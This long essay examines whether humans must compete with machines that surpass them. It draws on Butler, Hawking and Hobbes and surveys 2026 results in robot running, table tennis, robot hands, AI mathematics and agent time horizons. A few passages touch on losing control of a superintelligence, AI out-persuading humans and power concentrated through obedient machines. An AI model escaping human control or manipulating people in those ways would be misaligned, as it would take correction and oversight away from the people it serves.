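# Whether humans must compete with machines that exceed them in body and mind

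## What it means to compete with a machine

Engines have been stronger than people for more than two centuries, and computers now do better than people at a growing number of mental tasks. Many writers have concluded that people and machines are rivals, or soon will be, and that people will lose. This conclusion covers several different fears, including that machines will take people's work, replace humanity as the leading species, or seize control of it by force. The economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists who have written about the matter have meant different things by "competition".

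### The question as Butler and Hawking put it

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who later became known as a novelist, wrote it and signed it "Cellarius". According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, Butler had obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he reached the colony. He had already published an anonymous dialogue in the same paper between a defender and a critic of Darwin's theory.

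Butler's letter applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. He argued that machines had developed from the simple lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, far faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdom. Designs lasted if people found them useful, much as living things lasted through natural selection. People were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that people would in time find themselves "the inferior race".

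Butler gave two answers to what would follow once machines became superior to people. In the first, man becomes to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and is probably better off than in his "present wild state". Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors, and he called the interests of the two races inseparable. At the end of the letter, however, he demanded "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is at least partly a joke, so it shouldn't be relied on as a forecast. But since both answers assume that machines will be superior, something other than superiority must determine whether the result is domestication or war.

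A century and a half later, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the argument its best-known modern form. In a BBC interview that the news site Rappler dates to 2 December 2014, he was asked about the new software that helped him speak. He replied that full artificial intelligence would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as adding, "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded." A machine that can rewrite its own design improves within days or months, while human bodies and brains change over many generations, which is a reason to expect the gap in ability to widen. In the quoted remarks, Hawking doesn't specify what people and machines would be competing for.

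In the same BBC report, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, replied that he expected people to remain in charge "for a decently long time". He thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them without limit, ignore and sideline them, or destroy them. Hawking's premise about speed is compatible with all three outcomes.

### Outperforming and competing

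To outperform someone is to do a task better than they do, whether or not anything is at stake between the two. People often say "compete" when they mean only this. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, was writing about ability when he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and he mentioned chess as a possible place to start. The paper proposed a test in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing liked the test because it drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man "for losing in a race against an aeroplane". He added that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man who tried to pass for a machine. So by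 1950 machines already outperformed people in speed of travel and in arithmetic, and nobody thought of aeroplanes or adding machines as enemies.

Competition in the full sense requires that two parties want the same thing, that there is not enough of it for both, and that no accepted rule settles who gets it. Thomas Hobbes described these conditions in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that two men who desire the same thing, "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy", become enemies. Without government, he argued, there is no common power and therefore no law, so there is no "mine" and "thine", and each man has only what he can get for as long as he can keep it.

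The condition about rules covers only rules of allocation, such as wills, queues and property titles, which determine who receives something regardless of how hard or how well the parties strive. Races and markets are full of rules, but a competition can have rules of conduct and still be a competition. The rules of a race, for example, only limit how the runners may strive, and the medal still goes to whoever finishes first. Rules of this kind make a competition less dangerous without ending it.

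"Seeking" also has to be understood broadly. Trees compete for light without wanting it, because each needs light and takes it from the others. A machine with no aims may likewise use up something that a living creature depends on, or it may serve its owner's aim.

A car would beat a runner in any race, but this makes no difference to the runner because she and the driver have no shared aim. She wants to win a medal or stay healthy, while the driver wants to get across town. If both wanted the same strip of road at the same moment, they would have a shared aim and the road would be scarce, and traffic law would decide who could use it.

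Whether a chess player competes with an engine is harder to decide. The engine selects moves that lead towards checkmate, so in a thin sense it has the same aim as the player, and because only one side can win, they compete within that game. But professionals depend on titles and prize money, which are scarce, and tournament rules that the players accept reserve these for humans. When a player secretly consults an engine during a tournament, the opponent has a grievance against the player who cheated, not the engine.

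Scarcity is the condition for competition that is missing between a typist and a word processor. The machine helps the typist finish pages without taking any from her, and while the office wants more pages, it can use both. But scarcity can come back. Suppose an office with six typists needs a fixed number of letters, and three typists with word processors can do the work of all six. The remaining three must look for other work, and their immediate rivals are the other typists and any managers who have started to type for themselves.

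The horse and the tractor meet all three conditions, although neither is aware of it. The farmer pays for the horse's feed and the tractor's fuel, cannot afford both, and is bound by no rule that reserves money for the horse. The horse has no wish to plough, but it depends on ploughing for its feed. That dependence was enough for working horses to nearly disappear from mechanised farms, without anyone bearing them ill will. A person in the horse's place would have one large advantage, because people can own tractors and vote on how resources are shared.

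Two armies that claim the same valley also meet every condition, but each aims to disable the other as well. They can be at war without shooting, since Hobbes held that war consists in a known readiness to fight, just as bad weather consists in a tendency to rain over many days. He described the forts and guns on quiet frontiers as "a posture of war".

In four of these five cases, a machine far exceeds the person or animal at the task, but only the horse is sure to lose something it depends on to live.

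### Four kinds of competition

The horse and the armies both face real rivals, but they could lose different things in different ways, so it helps to sort competition into four kinds.

| Kind | What is at stake | What decides it | What "winning" means for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | A title, a prize, standing | Performance under agreed rules | Performing better |
| Market | Paid work and the income from it | What buyers choose at the going price | Earning a living |
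| Selection | Continued existence, and number of copies or descendants | Which forms last and multiply | Surviving |
| Conflict | Control over resources, institutions and persons | Force, threats or deceit | Staying in charge |

A market usually has many winners, unlike a contest, which usually has one. Econlib, an online library of economics, notes that firms strive to survive, and that a firm can do so without being the only survivor. Someone who comes second to a machine has therefore lost a contest but may lose very little in a market, depending on what else buyers want and what the machine costs. A market also differs from a fight. Econlib's *The Blurry Line Between Competition and Cooperation* explains that rules and reputations discipline market rivals, unlike wolves loose in a pen of sheep, and that anyone who turns to fraud or theft has stepped outside the market. If a machine or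 its owner gained market share by theft, that would belong in the table's conflict row instead of its market row.

*Two Concepts of Competition* (2022), by the philosopher Shai Agmon, distinguishes parallel competition, in which competitors each do as well as they can on separate paths, like sprinters in lanes, from friction competition, in which they clash, like boxers. Machines that do paid work mostly compete in parallel. A translation program lowers the price of a translator's work without interfering with how well she does it. This is one reason effort and skill may protect her less than she expects. Both of Agmon's concepts describe institutions that people design for some social benefit, and neither selection nor war fits that description well.

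Selection is the kind of competition that readers most easily mistake for a fight. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin warned that he used "struggle for existence" in a "large and metaphorical sense". Two dogs in a famine struggle with each other over food. A plant at the edge of a desert is also said to struggle against drought, although nothing attacks it and Darwin thought it more proper to say that it depends on moisture. Hawking's word "superseded" fits this sense of competition, because a species can die out without anyone intending it harm. The argument that market and military pressures will favour machines over people is also about selection in this sense.

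Scarcity of goods does not explain all conflict. Hobbes listed three causes: competition, which makes men attack for gain; diffidence, meaning distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. A man who wants nothing his neighbour owns may still strike first because he cannot be sure that the neighbour will not, and Hobbes thought this the most reasonable precaution. Distrust can fit the three conditions if security is treated as the scarce good, since whatever makes one side safe may leave the other exposed. But an abundance of goods would then not guarantee peace between people and machines capable of harming each other.

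### Three senses of "must"

People who say that humans must compete with superior machines may mean that superiority alone creates rivalry. The runner, the chess player and the typist are evidence against this. Hobbes's account is a stronger objection, because in it rivalry comes from equality. The weakest man can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or in league with others, so all men have similar hopes of getting what they want, and men with similar hopes come into conflict. A machine far beyond people in strength and intellect would have less to fear from them and, on this reasoning, less cause to quarrel.

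But near-equality also gives people a reason to accept rules, since each of them can be hurt. Chopra's *Dehumanization As Prerequisite For Moral Failure* quotes David Hume on a rational species living among humans but so inferior "both of body and mind" that it could offer no resistance. Hume thought humanity would oblige people to treat such creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they could hold no property. Beside machines that exceeded them in body and mind, people would be the weaker species. The machines' superiority would still create neither a shared aim nor scarcity, but it may remove the accepted rules that had kept both sides from fighting over scarce things they both wanted. This claim is narrower than Butler's or Hawking's and harder to dismiss.

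A different claim is that rivalry follows from how people make the machines. Three terms from the AI debate are relevant here. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any work a person can do, which in economic arguments includes physical work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. The definitions of AGI and superintelligence concern only performance. A shared aim arises, if at all, through poor alignment, when a system pursues something that people also need.

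Researchers disagree about how near superintelligence is. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark says that what is new is how close machines have come, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Resolving their disagreement about when machines will outperform people in general would not settle whether people and machines will be rivals.

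The remaining sense of "must" is that other people force the competition. A firm that dislikes automation may buy the machines anyway because its competitors have, and a government may do the same with weapons. Hobbes wrote that men who would gladly "be at ease within modest bounds" cannot last long on defence alone while others expand. Butler similarly thought people would go on developing machines, even ones able to reproduce, because "man's interest lies in that direction". In such cases people are competing with each other through machines, so perfect alignment would not help much. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, fears that if companies did succeed in controlling superintelligence, they would create an extreme concentration of power, with the machines obedient to "a tiny handful of people".

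### Four senses of "win"

The last column of the table lists four things people might mean by winning, and it is possible to have some without the others. Chess players no longer outperform engines, but some still earn a living at chess. Pensioners live without wages, and a whole population might do the same on the income from machines if it owned them or could tax their owners. Butler's domesticated humans live comfortably but have no control. Ministers routinely direct engineers and generals who know far more than they do, so staying in charge does not require being the best. It is unclear whether people could stay in charge if the gap in ability were much larger. The example of ministers is weak evidence that they could, because the generals are also human and depend on the same laws.

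Arguments about AI often conflate these senses. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The study used a group of language models to break down 1,943 conclusions by guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast into their premises. It then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and tested whether one speaker could consistently hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk from AI, but in only 37% of those on jobs. An optimist and a pessimist about work could therefore often both be right, for instance if one were talking about average income and the other about particular occupations. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of expert opinion, and language models did the sorting, though two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty speakers.

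The real disagreements were seldom about present facts. In Koçak and colleagues' reading, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands, whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy, and how much disruption a beneficial change can justify. On existential risk, the study compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects gradual progress in which people develop a countermeasure to every new danger, much as they developed filters for spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and holds that a failure of that size allows no second attempt. If he is right, people could not learn from losing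 control of a superintelligence the way a chess player can learn from losing to an engine.

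## Where machines outdo human bodies, and where they do not

Machines surpassed people in raw power generations ago. A labourer doing heavy work averages about 75 watts over an eight-hour day. An ordinary petrol lawnmower engine delivers around 3,000 watts, as much as forty such labourers, and runs for as long as someone keeps filling the tank. The labourer's output for the whole day is 0.6 kilowatt-hours, an amount of electricity that costs well under a dollar.

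This defeat did not make people and engines enemies, because an engine has no aims and its owner decides what it does. The two also hardly compete for supplies, since engines burn coal or oil, which people cannot eat. Some people who had sold little besides muscle lost their work, as horses did. But a farmer keeps a horse mainly to pull things, while a labourer can also work with hands and eyes. When an engine lifts a beam, someone still has to guide the beam into place, bolt it down and notice if it has cracked. How well machines do this remaining physical work is a more useful measure than strength of how far they have overtaken human bodies.

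### Running

On 19 April 2026 a two-legged robot built by Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon the month before. A year earlier the winning robot took 2:40:42, a time many casual joggers can beat.

According to Mint (2026), the winning robot steered itself. Another Honor robot finished sooner, in 48:19, but a person controlled it remotely, and the scoring rules favoured autonomy. About 40% of the robots ran autonomously. In 2025, operators had to guide most of the robots throughout, and only six teams finished, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), an article on a Chinese state website.

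Semafor's *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) contradicts this account, reporting that the winner crashed, needed help from people and was under remote control. Semafor published on the day of the race and may have confused the two Honor robots, but the winning time is still better established than the claim that the robot ran unaided.

The course was also easier than a city street. The robots and 12,000 human runners used parallel courses to avoid collisions, according to The Decoder's *Humanoid robots outrun humans at Beijing's second robot half marathon*. Honor's engineers had spent a year on the winner, giving it legs 90 to 95 centimetres long and a liquid cooling system borrowed from smartphones.

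A few months later, on 25 August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, beating the human record of 9.58 seconds that Usain Bolt set in 2009. Three days earlier, the best robot time had been 9.39 seconds. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) identifies the sprinter as Tiangong Ultra and reports that it also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than any human has run.

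ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that the robot ran into the padded barrier at the end of the track and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the robot's time a significant milestone, because balance, impacts and control all become harder as speed rises. He thought the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles, and recover from a mistake and carry on working.

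### Table tennis

A table-tennis player faces an opponent who tries to make every shot awkward, whereas a runner can largely ignore the other runners. Ace, a robot from Sony's research arm, Sony AI, plays table tennis without human control. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* reports that nine cameras locate the ball in three dimensions, while three other units follow it with moving mirrors and telephoto lenses to measure its spin. These units contain event-based cameras, in which each pixel registers only changes in brightness, so they can detect fast motion without waiting for a complete frame.

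Ace learned to rally through reinforcement learning, in which a neural network is adjusted by trial and error to favour actions that lead to higher numerical rewards. Most of this training took place in simulation, where Sony's engineers modelled the ball's flight, its bounce off the table and its contact with the racket. They chose the serves through a separate search and then tested them on the real robot.

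*Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (2026), the *Nature* paper that introduced the robot Ace, covers matches from April 2025. Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, though it won one game against them. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* describes the elite players as competitive athletes with over ten years' experience who train about 20 hours a week.

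A year later Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight of them between February and April 2026, and Ace won at least once against seven. They included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world ranking, and Miu Hirano, who had once been fifth. Ace won every match against three of the four women but was less consistent against the men, winning half of its matches against one and a third against another. Ono, the only opponent it never beat, had the lowest career-best ranking of the eight, so rankings don't fully predict how well a player will do against Ace.

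This is the company's own account. The matches before 25 March had no external umpires, all were best of three games, and nearly all the players were meeting Ace for the first time. Someone who had practised against it for a month might do better. Still, the gain within a year is large, and Sony AI attributes it mostly to retraining. The engineers enlarged the networks, trained them on shots recorded in matches with stronger players, and rewarded the robot for moving early to where it would meet the ball. They also made the robot lighter and fitted stronger motors. Part of Ace's advantage is its reaction time, which is less than a tenth of an elite player's. The professionals could still put more spin on the ball.

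Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She also thought top players would want to practise with it. People tend to see a machine as something to practise with when it outperforms them but cannot compete for their medals.

### Hands

None of these feats depends on fingers. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests in simulation whether software can control a pair of robot hands with 20 driven joints each. Human operators wearing motion-tracking gloves steered the simulated hands through 50 tasks, such as opening a laptop, hammering a nail and stacking blocks. Eight AI systems then learned from up to 18,000 recordings of these performances, about 56 hours in all, and tried each task 100 times. Each attempt could last three times as long as a fairly slow human demonstration. The best system succeeded in 29.1% of its attempts.

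The researchers also tried GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with no training on the tasks and ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 5.2% of them. The results vary greatly with what the fingers have to do:

| Kind of task (all in simulation) | Eight trained systems, average | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing or rolling without a grasp | 51% | 35% |
| Moving hinges, drawers and lids | 43% | 7% |
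| Picking up and placing | 35% | 7% |
| Working triggers, buttons and knobs | 14% | 2% |
| Pouring or filling | 13% | 0% |
| Turning an object in the hand | 11% | 8% |
| Using a held tool on another object | 3% | 0% |
| Fitting parts together precisely | 2% | 0% |

People completed all of these tasks with the same simulated hands. The recordings exclude failed human attempts, so they don't give a human success rate to compare with those in the table. But they do show that the design of the hands does not explain the AI systems' failures.

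The systems often reached the right object but then failed to control how they handled it. In one task, the hands had to move a computer mouse onto its pad and then click it, and 443 of 800 attempts ended because a finger pressed a button too early. In another, the hands had to set two knobs and hold both in position. Each knob reached its target in about half of the 800 attempts, but both were on target at the same time in only 38, and only 5 attempts succeeded. When the hands lost the correct angle of a laptop screen, they had nearly always pushed it too far, and the sprinter in Beijing had similar trouble stopping.

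GPT-6 failed in a different way. Its notes during one attempt included the sensible warning that "neither object has yet visibly moved, so do not lift or click yet", but the attempt still failed. Luo and colleagues caution that the test also measured the interface. The model had to specify the position of every finger joint from images and joint readings, without a sense of touch or a ready-made grasping routine, and 39% of its attempts ended because it had used up its allowed calls. A better interface might raise the score considerably.

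Most useful work consists of several such actions in a row. In *DexArena*, also a simulation study, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided ten household and industrial jobs into 30 stages and tested six methods on the single stages and on the whole jobs. The methods' average success rates on single stages ranged from 28% to 61%. On whole jobs, the best result was 8%, for assembling furniture, and nearly all the others were zero. The team had not yet verified some of the results for one method.

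This collapse is larger than the failure rates of the separate stages would predict. When each stage was tested separately, one method that imitates human recordings opened a cabinet in 94% of attempts, picked out a bottle in 68%, unscrewed its cap in 62% and poured out the contents in 100%. If the stages were independent, it would finish the whole job about 40% of the time, but it failed in all 50 attempts. This is probably because each separate test began from a valid starting position, whereas in the full job each stage begins wherever the previous one left the bottle, the cap and the robot's arm.

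Unfamiliar surroundings also reduced performance, though by much more for some methods than others. When Ping and colleagues repeated the same stages in three kitchens the systems had not trained in, one method's average fell from 54% to 18%, while another's fell only from 52% to 49%.

Physical robots do better at some of this and show similar weaknesses elsewhere. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys the field up to November 2026. Grasping is the most mature skill, and one system picked up 94.6% of 512 real objects. Robot hands already sort parcels and assemble small electronic and car parts. But Pei rates deployment in households as low, and the best long studies in homes still use simple grippers instead of fingered hands. One such study reached 81% success over 109 tasks in ten homes. The company LiberAI reports that its robot succeeded in 36% of trials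 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, but in only 10.5% when the task had several steps.

Restaurant operators want much more than this. According to Pei, they typically expect a robot to complete more than 95% of its tasks before they commit to it, and one two-armed food-assembly system reached 75% after 26 hours of training. At the Beijing games in August, a separate event for robot hands included picking up beans with tweezers, hammering nails and weighing out powder to within half a gram. The organisers gave autonomous runs twice the weight of remotely controlled ones, yet qualifying was much harder for autonomous entries.

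### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is the generalization that sensing and handling objects is easy for people but hard for machines, while the reverse is true of formal reasoning.

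Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much their brains are computing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it. Another explanation is that people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning for computers to learn from, but hardly anyone has recorded what their fingers do and feel while threading a needle. A third is that when objects touch, a tiny error in position or force can change what happens next, so a plan that is nearly right may fail completely.

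Recent results help to choose between these explanations. Running has proved easier for robots than using tools, even though animals were running long before any of our ancestors picked up a hammer. If the age of a skill determined its difficulty, running would be the harder of the two. Evolution may still explain why machines could do arithmetic before they could walk, but it is a poor guide to which bodily skills they acquire first.

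The kind of contact a task involves explains the order better. A runner's feet strike a fairly flat surface, and a racket meets the ball for about a thousandth of a second. Engineers can simulate both well enough for a robot to practise in simulation. Unscrewing a cap is harder to simulate because several fingers slip, press and let go at different moments. Ping and colleagues took successful human performances and replayed the same movements in the simulator from the same starting state. The replays succeeded 98% of the time for opening and closing things, but only 65% of the time for insertion and assembly. A robot therefore has to sense small deviations and correct them as it goes, rather than just repeat a correct movement.

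Experiments also support the explanation from data. When Luo and colleagues raised the number of recordings from 10 to 438, one system's success at placing a ball in a bowl rose from 7% to 83%. In another experiment that Pei describes, task completion rose from 30% to 71% as the training video, filmed from people's own point of view, grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. But quantity isn't the only factor. The precision tasks in HandsOn had slightly more recordings each than the pick-and-place tasks but had far worse results. LiberAI found that 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves were more useful than two million hours of web video.

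The paradox is probably due partly to selective attention, since people don't remark on tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both. GPT-6, with its sensible notes and clumsy finger movements, is still an example of the gap within a single system, subject to the reservation about its interface.

On balance, the new results weaken the paradox but do not refute it. Moravec listed mobility among the things that are hard for machines, but running no longer is. Ace shows that fast perception and movement can also reach a professional standard in a game with physics that engineers can model. The paradox still holds for handling varied objects through sustained contact over many steps.

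That remainder may not be permanent. The winning robot's speed in the half-marathon tripled in a year, and a success rate of 3% with tools might rise as quickly. But the comparison is uncertain, because running and table tennis can be simulated accurately and have simple measures of success. Ping and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet accurately simulate how a many-fingered hand makes contact with objects, so even a robot that mastered their tests might perform poorly in a real kitchen.

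### What a general-purpose body would need

A robot can break a record by doing one thing very well, once, on a prepared course. The standard that matters for wages is whether a general-purpose robot can do thousands of things acceptably, for months, in places nobody has prepared for it. As long as machines fall short of that, physical work may continue to support wages.

Most obviously, a robot needs to be reliable over long sequences. To finish a ten-step job 95% of the time, it must complete each step about 99.5% of the time, if the steps are independent. Few robots will reach that rate by never making a mistake, so a useful one has to notice and correct its mistakes, which people do constantly and hardly consider a skill. For example, it has to notice that the cap is still on a bottle and go back a step.

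A robot hand would also need touch, since the fingers often hide the object from the cameras just when the grip matters most. Touch sensors differ so much in design that training on one carries over only partly to another. In one test that Pei cites, a real robot hand relying on touch alone grasped objects in 27% of attempts. Safety standards for robots that work beside people set limits for arms, but Pei found none that covers the ways a many-fingered hand can pinch or crush.

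Finally, a robot's body has to last. One manufacturer rates its hand for 300,000 grasps. Pei calculates that this would last 30 to 38 days at 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, although nobody has measured how often such hands need replacing. Pei proposes that a kitchen robot should run for hundreds of hours between failures, need human help no more than about once an hour at busy times, and take at most one and a half times as long as a skilled worker to do a task. Human skin and tendons repair themselves overnight, but a robot with worn fingers needs a technician. This dependence on people would also put machines at a disadvantage in any conflict with them.

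## Where machines outdo human minds, and whether that matters more

Machines overtook people at a good deal of mental work, which requires no manual dexterity, while robots were still failing to unscrew caps. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Each program could only play its own game, so the person it beat was still better at almost every other mental task. By contrast, a single language model in 2026 can write software, prove theorems and argue with voters.

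### Mathematics

Progress is easiest to measure in mathematics. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, about five years ago OpenAI gave a model and children aged nine to twelve the same test of simple arithmetic problems. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, a result that delighted the researchers.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a much harder test, FrontierMath, whose top tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. The two scores come from different versions of the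 test, because Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in between. But even if half of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, excluding them would have raised the 5% only to about 10%.

Mathematicians already knew the answers to those problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom instead gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026, taken from a public list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system worked without human help on a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

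Models have done far more with larger resources and a mathematician's guidance. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had developed with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library checked it within a day using several independent programs and certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

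It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the machine. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he first directed the project towards a promising approach. Adamczewski and Bloom, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, warn that such announcements seldom reveal the failed attempts, the cost or the amount of human guidance. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems in October and said almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt. If so, there was little guidance, but the success rate is still unknown. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI and had shared it with colleagues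 months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it, and if it is right, a person proved the hypothesis without AI at about the same time.

In November five outside physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether equations that physicists use every day are mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten Balabans would have completed it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model's advantage was that it supplied a large amount of scarce expert labour, not that it thought in a way people can't. Witten guesses that the second part of the problem, which lacks such groundwork, is "pretty far off". Such guesses have been unreliable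 lately, since Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Unfamiliar games and persuasion

Mathematics suits machines because its rules are fixed and a program can check the answers. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every environment, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

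ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The lower score comes from a standard harness used for every company's model, and the higher one from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The higher score may be more relevant to anyone who has to work beside these systems, because firms will use whatever software makes a model work best, though people had to design that software.

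Machines have also overtaken experts at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. So the mental lead extends beyond formal subjects. But in persuasion, as in mathematics, an experimenter can quickly find out whether an attempt worked.

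### Reliability and judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure how much work a model can do unsupervised, which an employer cannot learn from a high test score. It uses a measure called a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

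For most purposes, failing half the time is not good enough. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. An employer who can tolerate one failure in five therefore has to assign much shorter tasks, and one who needs 95% success, like the restaurant operators who want robots, would have to assign even shorter ones.

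METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists other limits. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, who would be slower than an experienced colleague. METR also regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because too few of its tasks were long enough. In March, METR (2026) corrected its statistical method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

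In November, METR released a new version with longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports at second hand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

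Figures from inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

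| Research task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's September figures, people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI agents completed successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

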